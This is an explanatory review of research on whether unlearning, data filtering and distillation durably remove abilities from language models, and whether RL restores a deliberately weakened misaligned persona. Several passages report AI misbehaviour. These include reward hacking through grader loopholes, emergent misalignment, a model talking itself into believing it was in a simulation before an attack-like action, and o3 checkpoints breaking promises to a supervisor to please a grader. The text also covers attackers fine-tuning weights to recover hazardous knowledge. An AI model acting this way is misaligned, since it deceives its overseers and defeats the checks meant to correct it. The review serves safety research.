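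Unlike someone who publishes a model's weights, the developer controls every later update. It can test a copy of the model during the RL run and repeat the defence when it starts to fail. It can also build protection into the training itself. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), written for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, points out that a defence applied only beforehand can't adjust to more steps or a higher learning rate. It adds a second stage, which gives less weight to examples that look harmful during fine-tuning. In RL, a developer could similarly reduce the weight of high-scoring answers that look misaligned, but it would first have to recognise them. The weighting in *Antibody* is designed for compliant answers to openly harmful requests, which are far easier to spot than a program that cheats its tests.

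## How much of an unlearned ability returns with further training?

Training on harmless biology text brought back hazardous knowledge that TAR was meant to remove. The text could hardly have contained the answers, so TAR had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Other unlearning methods can be tested the same way, by training the model on text that lacks the answers and checking whether the knowledge returns.

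### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start with facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of 785 events in the twentieth century. The test has three steps:

1. Unlearn all 785 facts.
2. Retrain the model on 628 of them.
3. Ask it about the other 157.

Retraining can't have taught the model the last 157 answers, so if it now gets them right, they must have been in its weights all along.

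The ideal result has an exact definition. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Imagine a second world in which it began in 1949, with a model trained and then unlearned there in the same way. If nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from, unlearning has removed the fact. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

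Here $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ stands for the weights before unlearning, and $U$ is the unlearning procedure.

Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning procedures on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference raises the prediction loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on unwanted text, much like the first stage of TAR. The third procedure trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%. They used prose to unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model.

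For knowledge from pretraining, Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy by retraining after every unlearning method they tested. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent this. Retraining still brought back much of the targeted knowledge even when RMU had damaged the model so badly that it scored only 25% on knowledge it was meant to keep.

The 88% is a ratio of two scores, and lucky guesses inflate both. For example, if the original model scores 60% on questions with four choices and the retrained one scores 53%, the ratio is 88%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the share of real knowledge that returned is $(53 - 25)/(60 - 25)$, or 80%, which is still most of it.

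The results were different for random birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before testing unlearning. RMU still did badly, but recovery after the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, the two methods came close to real removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so tests on invented facts can make unlearning look better than it is. The same caution applies to personas, because researchers also added the owl preference and Ducky's traits late in training, whereas a villain's general competence comes from pretraining.

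A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the facts may still be in the network. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

### Recovery that nobody intended

Benign relearning is the return of unlearned material through training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. Hu and colleagues trained a model to unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. Fine-tuning it on general descriptions of the characters then made it reproduce the passage. Łucki and colleagues found that even data on unrelated topics can restore unlearned knowledge.

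Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how much data this takes. They put a 6-billion-parameter model, Yi-6B, through 100 successive rounds of unlearning on research abstracts and computer code, until its accuracy on that material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned it on three kinds of data, in amounts up to the size of the unlearned set:

| Amount of data | Unlearned material itself | Related material the model was meant to keep | Unrelated text |
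|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Before this fine-tuning, the researchers tried to recover the ability by paraphrasing the inputs, adding a jailbreak, showing the model five examples and storing its weights at lower precision. Accuracy never rose above 0.03%. A developer who tested the model only with prompts would have concluded that the ability was gone.

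The scores in the first column reflect both uncovering old knowledge and teaching it again, because the model trained on the material in the test. The scores in the last column are hard to interpret because unlearning this aggressive also ruins the model's predictions on other text. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. Training on unrelated text may therefore have restored a general ability to predict language, which would raise the score on almost anything. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about particular facts. But it is more relevant to the persona proposal, which aims at general incompetence, because training on unrelated text largely reversed a general collapse.

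At a learning rate five times higher, the damage was permanent, but the model was useless for everything. Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, selective forgetting with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the unwanted material fell to 37.8%, and retraining on related text raised it only to 46.9%. But the method also lowered accuracy on the material they wanted to keep by almost ten points, and they didn't retrain this model on the unwanted material itself. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of that material had been enough to restore performance.

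*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this effect of harmless data depends more on sentence structure than on topic. Many researchers had assumed that the data has to share a topic with the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues took a model that knew the biographies of 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tested whether it could give those authors' full names from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and some of the answers included the missing names. The other contained questions worded like the test questions, but only about authors the model still remembered.

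After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted text, training on questions about other authors' names restored the forgotten names within a few updates. Training on further questions about the forgotten authors restored none of them.

Yoon and colleagues traced the recovery to the wording of the answers used in unlearning. Every answer began with nearly the same words, such as "The full name of the author is", and ended with a different name. Because every example trained the model against the same opening words, it unlearned them more thoroughly than the names. Training on other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the names again.

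The evidence is weaker outside this artificial setting. When the researchers repeated an earlier study with the same number of training steps for each dataset, "lorem ipsum" filler restored Harry Potter trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter did. This is evidence against the topic explanation, but filler text hardly shares a sentence structure with trivia questions either. All three datasets scored between 0.18 and 0.19 on the researchers' similarity measure, which counts single-character edits. Perhaps almost any training weakens some kinds of suppression.

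As a partial remedy, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model couldn't succeed by suppressing one phrase. After 50 steps of this unlearning, the names didn't return during retraining, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

The training data that restores an unlearned ability looks ordinary, which is troubling for a developer. Post-training uses thousands of dialogues and problems in a few standard formats. A search for dangerous topics would not flag a set of questions about authors' names, and the people preparing the set would have no reason to worry. A company could therefore undo its own safeguard while teaching the model to handle customer records. To find out, it would have to repeat the test on held-out facts after each stage of post-training.

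The same thing could happen to a weakened persona. If all the examples of a stupid villain open with a similar boast, the model may associate the incompetence with the boast. Training the Assistant on answers with a similar opening could then weaken that association, even if no villain appears in the data. Varying the examples would be a sensible precaution.

### How to read a relearning curve

The test on held-out facts works because practice on one fact doesn't teach another. But practising a skill on some problems helps with others, just as someone who practises half the problems in an algebra book will get better at the other half. Recovery alone therefore doesn't show that a skill was hidden, so researchers have to compare how fast different models learn.

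The reference is a model that never saw the unwanted data, and Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe matching one as the traditional goal of unlearning. Suppose a researcher trains such a model and an unlearned one on the same data. These are invented scores on a test with four choices, on which the original model scored 68%:

| Training steps | Unlearned model | Model that never saw the data |
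|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 50 | 50% | 27% |
| 200 | 63% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 67% | 66% |

Before further training, the unlearned model and the model never taught the subject appear equally weak on it, and by the end both have nearly caught up with the original model. A reader who saw only the final scores could wrongly conclude that unlearning worked as well as never teaching the subject, or that the unlearned model's recovery shows it had kept all its knowledge.

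The number of training steps each model takes to reach a threshold gives a clearer answer. The unlearned model reaches 50% after 50 steps and the reference model after 1,000, so most of what the unlearned model regained was probably still in its weights. If it had also needed about 1,000 steps, unlearning would have been as good as never teaching the subject, even though the ability eventually came back.

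The threshold affects the size of the gap. At 66%, the unlearned model needs 1,000 steps and the reference 5,000, so the ratio is a fifth instead of a twentieth. The learning rate also matters, because a rate that works well for one model may work poorly for the other. A fair comparison uses each model's fastest recovery across several learning rates.

A second reference model, trained on all the data, shows how much ability there was to lose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a case without this reference. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes from its training data. Fine-tuning on such genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, but the size of the recovery is hard to judge because nobody knows how well an unfiltered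 Evo 2 would have performed.

### Copying only what the model shows

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether making a model behave like one that never had an ability is enough to stop the ability from returning with further training. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

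The two models stopped matching once they were trained on Korean. Over 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the English-only one. But a student with random initial weights, trained on the same outputs from the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The same pattern appeared with models that kept addition and subtraction but were supposed to lose multiplication and division. Models that give nearly the same answers can therefore differ greatly in how easily further training restores an ability.

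One practical method is to apply ordinary unlearning, which hides the ability, and then distil the unlearned model into a new network. The new network learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so it does not pick up abilities that remain only in that model's weights. In some tests the new network resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The unlearning still has to work well. The benefit was smaller for one arithmetic model that, before distillation, had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to lose, and only 62% on the skills it was meant to keep.

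Training a new network costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the old network remains. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage, using the unlearned model as the teacher. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining required.

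They scored resistance on a scale from ordinary unlearning to filtering:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{distilled}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Each $P$ is a model's performance on the unwanted ability after relearning. In the invented example, the unlearned model scored 63% after 200 steps and the reference scored 33%. A distilled model that scored 39% would have a robustness of $(39 - 63)/(33 - 63) = 0.8$, which is four fifths of the way from the unlearned model to a model never trained on the data.

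The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge. Distillation slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. This explanation is plausible, but the strongest evidence for distillation still comes from very small models.

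### Leaving the material out

Filtering removes unwanted material before pretraining, so the model learns much less of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents related to biological threats, and in some versions a classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

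O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as unfiltered models with the best post-training safeguards. The attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers think an attacker would find it harder to collect good data than to get enough computing power.

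The test with harmless data is more relevant to ordinary post-training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. Developers are therefore much less likely to restore hazardous knowledge by accident if the model never had it.

Filtering individual tokens can be more effective than dropping whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed a 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about a 30th to match the document-filtered one.

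These large factors describe how much the models lost in pretraining, which isn't the same as how long they take to recover. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured recovery directly, again with medicine. For models with about a billion parameters, they counted how many tokens of medical text each one needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Treatment | Medical tokens needed |
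|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, with suppression throughout pretraining | 2.09 million |

The models were pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so the document-filtered one caught up with about 1/200,000 as much text. That looks very different from resistance to 305 million tokens, but the choice of threshold probably explains much of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and layout, while the biology tests required particular facts. Small models also learn little medicine even from unfiltered data, which makes the threshold easy to reach.

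The best result in the table came from Glarou and Jaggi, who followed every 50 ordinary pretraining steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Relearning then took about 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone, while using RMU after pretraining raised the amount only 1.5 times. The advantage grew with model size. This result gives some support to the commenter's idea of creating a weakness during pretraining, though here the weakness was ignorance of one subject, and it affected every persona.

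### From facts to a villain's competence

Filtering and distillation suit abilities the model can do without, such as Korean in an English-speaking assistant, but not a villain's programming skill, because the Assistant needs that skill too.

Distillation doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the teacher has a clever Assistant persona and a stupid villain persona. A fresh student trained on the outputs of both will learn to program by imitating the Assistant and to make mistakes by imitating the villain. Its weights will then contain the programming skill again, along with a rule about when to use it.

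Even successfully removing knowledge from a model leaves its general competence in place. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A misaligned persona with a search engine could likewise look up missing knowledge and use it. Filtering villains out of the pretraining data isn't a solution either, since removing toxic text hasn't reliably made models resist harmful fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in few documents but poorly for propensities, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact.

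The researchers also had another model rewrite the biology documents with false information, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of pretraining. This is close to teaching a harmful persona to be wrong. The false documents added no clear protection beyond filtering, and they often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

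The closest analogy to a model that is competent as the Assistant but incompetent as a villain is an experiment that Deeb and Roger designed to make their own test fail. They taught a model invented birthdays while training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half, to suppress some of the birthdays and preserve others. The knowledge was therefore still in the early layers, and the later layers controlled which birthdays the model revealed. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

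A deficit that depends on the persona would be a similar rule. It might be harder to undo by accident, because ordinary post-training rarely elicits the villain persona and so might never change the rule. But training that rewarded the villain for good answers would only have to change that rule.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't extend to abilities such as coding, but a developer could adapt it by training the villain to answer chemistry and history questions correctly, then testing it on programming. If its programming rose to the Assistant's level after a few hundred examples, the training must have uncovered a skill the villain still had, because chemistry and history questions don't teach programming. If each subject had to recover separately, training on a few kinds of task would restore less of the villain's ability.

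## When should reinforcement learning be expected to restore a suppressed ability?

The fine-tuning experiments trained the model on correct answers, which was often enough to restore a suppressed ability. RL can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced it. What RL restores therefore depends on how often the model answers correctly and which persona it is enacting when it does.

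### Groups that carry no signal

With pass-or-fail rewards, a GRPO group changes the model only if some of its answers pass and others fail. If each of $G$ answers passes independently with probability $p$, the share of groups that carry any signal is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate | Groups that carry a signal | Groups needed for 35 with a success |
|---|---|---|
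| 0.1 | 81% | 43 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 63 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 2,200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 2.2 million |

The 35 in the last column comes from an experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million simple text games. In a typical game, the player faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer nearby. The key normally fails one time in five by chance, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A good player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a timely switch, then applied a form of GRPO that rewarded finishing the game.

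Half of the runs learned to switch when the starting model was expected to produce about 35 groups containing a winning switch over the whole run. One run in ten learned it with about 10 such groups, and nine in ten with about 80. The threshold varied with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, and the largest model had only 85 million weights. The threshold for a commercial model is therefore probably not 35, but the expected number of groups containing a success is still a sensible way to predict what RL can learn.

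The experiment also shows how a short RL run could mislead a developer. When at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the training games showed a timely switch, none of 90 runs learned to switch. RL reduced the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. But when the researchers trained for four or eight times as long at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. A weakened persona could similarly look even weaker after a short RL run and recover in a longer one.

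Recovery may also be sudden and general. The tests covered nine pairs of obstacle and tool. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on none of the pairs. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs, and on only some in the other 19. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching to it there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. If a villain's incompetence comes from one habit, such as giving up before checking an answer, success on a few kinds of task could restore its ability on many others. Separate deficits in different subjects might last longer, because the model would have to succeed in each subject to recover there.

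A developer can measure the success rate before training, but a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the rate is zero. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents with RL, describes a model that failed all eight attempts on 2,559 of 3,096 software tasks. After 25 steps of ordinary training, it had newly solved 33 tasks. This isn't surprising, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

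### Algorithms that models could not rediscover

Suppressing a model's knowledge doesn't always reduce its success rate to zero, since a capable model may be able to work out what it can no longer recall. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* with 20 well-known computer science algorithms. For each, they trained a model to stop revealing the algorithm when asked about it. They then gave the model a programming problem that needed that algorithm or one equally fast, and let it run code and revise its solution after feedback.

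The unlearning itself used GRPO and ran into the problem described above. Answers earned a reward only if they were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. At first, almost every answer revealed something and earned zero, which left little to learn from. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on refusals solved this. A developer's ordinary pipeline could accidentally restore a suppressed ability in the same way, if a supervised stage makes the first successes possible and a later RL stage reinforces them.

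Without hints, none of the three models recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms. These are the success rates for one of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on four algorithms:

| Algorithm | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (text search) | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Moore vote (finding a majority) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
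| Strassen (matrix multiplication) | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

A high-level hint produced at least one success on five of the nine missing algorithms. With step-by-step hints, both reasoning models succeeded at least once on all 20 algorithms. The step-by-step hints nearly describe the algorithm, so success with them mainly shows that the model can still write the program. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge was still in the model's weights.

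Zhao and colleagues measured what the models could do by reasoning and retrying, but didn't test whether further training would restore the algorithms. The signal formula gives a rough idea of how often RL would have a success to reinforce. Each score of zero comes from 128 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At that rate, 31% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, which is plenty for RL to learn from. But the true rate could also be one in a million, so 128 failures aren't enough to tell whether RL would restore the ability soon or never.

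Hints can also be used during training, where they would change the share of groups that carry a signal. About 93% of groups would carry one with the high-level hint for text search, but none would with the step-by-step hint for the majority problem, because every answer passes. The model would therefore learn the most from a moderately helpful prompt, though it would still have to transfer the skill to problems without the hint.

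The researchers also tried a weaker suppression that left the weights unchanged and only stopped the model from writing the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four reasoning models, but they still solved an average of 92.5% of the algorithms at least once. If a villain is weakened in a similar way, it would still succeed sometimes, and RL could reinforce those successes.

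### Two personas competing for one reward

Even when a weakened persona sometimes succeeds, it has to share the training with a much better Assistant. The policy gradient, which gives the direction of training that raises expected reward fastest, makes it possible to work out who benefits. Suppose the model chooses among several options with probabilities $\pi_i$, set by numbers $\theta_i$ through the usual softmax function. Option $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average over all options. Then

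$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* derives this equation and shows that an option's growth depends on how much better than average it is, multiplied by how often the model already chooses it. If two options earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead.

Some evidence suggests that real training follows a similar rule. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions of how behaviours would change during RL, based on how common each one was after supervised fine-tuning and how much advantage the reward gave it. These predictions were better than those based on starting frequency alone. The model's developers fitted one learning constant to a single run and compared the predictions with 318 post-training runs. Reward also levelled off near what the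 model could already achieve in its best of several attempts, which suggests that RL mostly made existing successes more reliable.

Now suppose a model uses the Assistant for a share $q = 0.99$ of its answers and the weakened villain for the rest. The Assistant succeeds with probability $a = 0.6$ and the villain with probability $b = 0.1$. The expected reward is

$$J = qa + (1-q)b$$

Let a separate adjustable number control each probability through the logistic function, so that a small change in the number changes a probability $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The gradients are then:

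- for the Assistant's competence, $q\,a(1-a) = 0.2376$
- for the villain's competence, $(1-q)\,b(1-b) = 0.0009$
- for using the Assistant instead of the villain, $q(1-q)(a-b) = 0.00495$

The gradient for improving the villain is 264 times smaller than the gradient for improving the Assistant, mostly because the villain rarely appears (a factor of 99) and partly because its success rate is low (a factor of 2.7). RL also starts to reduce the villain's use before it does much to repair it, because the gradient for using the villain less is 5.5 times larger than the gradient for improving it. If training follows these gradients until the Assistant succeeds 95% of the time, the villain's share of answers falls from 1% to about 0.85%, while its success rate rises from 10% to only about 10.2%.

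Individual GRPO updates show the same pattern. In a typical mixed group, the average reward is about 0.6, so a villainous answer that passes gets an advantage of about +0.8 and one that fails gets about −1.2. Since nine in ten of the villain's answers fail, most updates involving the villain make it less common.

The result depends on the gap between the two personas. Repair is faster than abandonment if $q(a-b)$ is smaller than $b(1-b)$, which here means the Assistant succeeds less than about 19% of the time. On tasks that hard, RL does little to favor one persona over the other.

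*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives a more general version of the argument. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, also describes RL. Let $s$ be 1 for a villainous answer and 0 for any other, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update changes the probability of each answer. The change in how often the model gives villainous answers is then

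$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait can therefore spread or disappear without affecting the reward, as long as it is correlated with something that does. When villainous answers are also incompetent, the covariance is negative and villainy becomes rarer. This is probably the best argument for coupling malice to incompetence, because training then reduces malice even if the grader can't recognise it. However, calculating $\omega$ requires the model from both before and after the update, so the equation can't predict how a long run will end.

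Soubki and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning can strengthen an unwanted behavior that is merely correlated with reward. They trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The training didn't directly reward trusting the user, but doing so had often led to a correct answer.

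### Shared weights and forced personas

In the two-persona model, each persona has its own competence, controlled by a separate number, but in a real network the personas share most of their weights.

If just 0.4% of each change to the Assistant's number carries over to the villain's, the villain improves as much from this spillover as from its own rewards. Suppose the Assistant's success rate rises from 60% to 95%. The villain's rate rises from 10% to about 13% if a tenth of the change carries over, 28% if half does, and 58% if all of it does. Any of these figures is possible, because in the forum experiments on skills learned in one style, easy skills carried over almost completely but chess did so only partly. In ordinary RL, spillover seems more likely to undo the weakening than any reward the villain earns itself.

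But ordinary RL can improve a shared skill without changing how often the villain uses it. Suppose the villain has access to everything the Assistant can do, but a learned rule lets it use that ability only one time in six. It then succeeds 10% of the time when the Assistant succeeds 60% of the time, and 16% when the Assistant reaches 95%. This is the most favourable case for the proposal, and a developer could recognise it by dividing the villain's success rate by the Assistant's throughout training. The rule is holding if the result stays near one sixth, but the weakness is wearing off if it rises.

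The calculation also changes if a prompt forces the model to answer as the villain, rather than leaving the persona open. All 16 answers in the group then come from the villain, so GRPO compares them with one another instead of with the Assistant's. At a success rate of 10%, 81% of these groups provide a training signal. A passing answer gets an advantage of about +3, compared with +0.8 in a mixed group. Training also no longer pushes the model away from the villain, because the prompt fixes the persona.

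In the two-persona model, forcing the villain on every prompt would raise its success rate from 10% to 60% in about two thirds of the training that the Assistant needs to go from 60% to 95%. An attacker who has the weights can easily do this. A company might accidentally do a little of it, for instance by rewarding the model for winning as a schemer in negotiation games or fiction. The closest experimental test of such a recovery is RL on password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

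### When the reward favours the villain

A loophole in the grader can make RL favour the villain without any special prompt. Suppose one task in twenty has a loophole that the villain exploits successfully 90% of the time. The Assistant never uses it and solves 60% of those tasks honestly. Averaged over all tasks, the villain's reward is 0.14 and the Assistant's is 0.6, so RL still favours the Assistant overall. But on the tasks with the loophole, RL favours the villain because its average reward is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the Assistant. A model that can tell which tasks have the loophole can learn to use the villain persona on those and the Assistant on the rest.

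A properly weakened villain should be bad at cheating too, which protects the coupling as long as the Assistant can do the task. If the villain exploits the loophole only 10% of the time, it earns less reward than the Assistant. But some tasks in a large training set are too hard for the model or impossible because of a mistake in the tests, and an honest Assistant earns no reward on these. A villain that appears in 1% of answers and cheats successfully in a tenth of those produces one success per thousand answers. About 1.6% of groups then contain a success, and the villain's answer is usually the only successful one in its group, which gives it an advantage of almost +3.9. By the count in the key-and-hammer experiment, roughly 2,200 groups of this kind would give even odds that the model learns to cheat during RL. That isn't many for a large company, so developers who rely on a weakened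 villain should look for impossible tasks before training begins.

Weakening the villain at least delays its return. Geodesic models a choice between a faithful solution that earns 0.8 on average and a hack that always earns 1. When the hack starts rare, training first improves the faithful solution and only later favours the hack. With just those two options, the policy gradient makes the hack's probability $h$ grow at about $0.4h^2$ while $h$ is small. A hack that starts at 0.1% therefore takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. Training on finite samples is less predictable, and in some of Geodesic's simulations the model happened to sample the hack early and then kept using it. Geodesic warns that such toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

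In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned reward hacking in the company's production RL environments. According to the forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, the models then became misaligned across a range of evaluations, as though learning to exploit the grader had brought out a misaligned persona. A training prompt that changed how the models understood the hacking also changed how far the misalignment spread, even though the models behaved the same way on the training tasks.

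This is the situation in which the weakening most needs to last. But nobody had weakened these models' misaligned personas beforehand, so the result doesn't show how quickly RL would have undone the weakening. The result also doesn't always recur. A commenter on another forum post reports that when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of production reward hacks, the model became strongly focused on reward but didn't develop emergent misalignment, much like OpenAI's o3-mini on real coding tasks.

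*RL creates split personas*, the post that drew the comment, offers an explanation for why some models seem well behaved in most conversations but cheat flagrantly in some tasks. An environment that rewards hacking teaches the model both that hacking is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in situations like that environment. Other training cancels most of the first lesson but leaves much of the second. The model ends up with whichever persona earns the most reward in each context, along with any beliefs that help the persona earn it.

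The account fits the example in which one task in twenty has a loophole. It also implies that a developer could test the misaligned persona in ordinary conversation and find it as incompetent as intended, even though a competent version appears in long programming tasks. The post presents no new experiments, and its author calls the idea far from proven. To check it, a developer would have to measure the persona's competence in the environments used for RL, especially those where the model has found a loophole.

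The same post suggests how RL could reach behaviour the model would never sample at the start. A slightly bad action earns a reward, which makes other bad actions in similar situations a little more likely, and some of those earn rewards too. If so, a starting success rate of zero offers less protection than the signal formula implies, because the rate can rise during training. The key-and-hammer models did something similar when they applied a rewarded habit to an obstacle they had never tried it on.

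### Misalignment without a villain

In all these examples, harmful behaviour comes from a recognisable villain. Sceptics of the persona approach object that the most dangerous systems won't look like villains. A model competently pursuing a bad goal would do better to behave like an ideal assistant until it had a reason not to. A penalty on the villainous state would never apply to a model that didn't enter that state.

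Some behaviour in current models already fits this description. *RL creates split personas* gives an example from an Anthropic report on hacking incidents. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities securing its connections. The post suggests that RL favours such reasoning because a model with a well-behaved persona almost never says that it is about to do something bad, and RL can't reinforce what the model never says. The model is more likely to produce an excuse, which RL can reinforce. It would then behave harmfully while still describing itself as the Assistant and keeping all of the Assistant's skill.

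Reward-seeking may be another case. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A model that refuses to fake a test result only because it expects a grader to catch it is reward-seeking without reward hacking. It scores well, behaves properly and doesn't seem villainous.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then received a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A larger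 difference between the copies' behavior indicated that the model's honesty depended more on its beliefs about the grader.

They applied the method to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
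| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as the type of quotation marks, though the strength of this trend varied. In a model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

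These results come from a few models and may depend on how a company runs its RL. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. Still, the o3 results are a problem for the proposal. The late checkpoint broke its promise to finish the work, so its dishonesty and its competence both helped it complete the task. Any incompetence attached to this kind of dishonesty would have lowered its reward, and RL would have tended to remove it.

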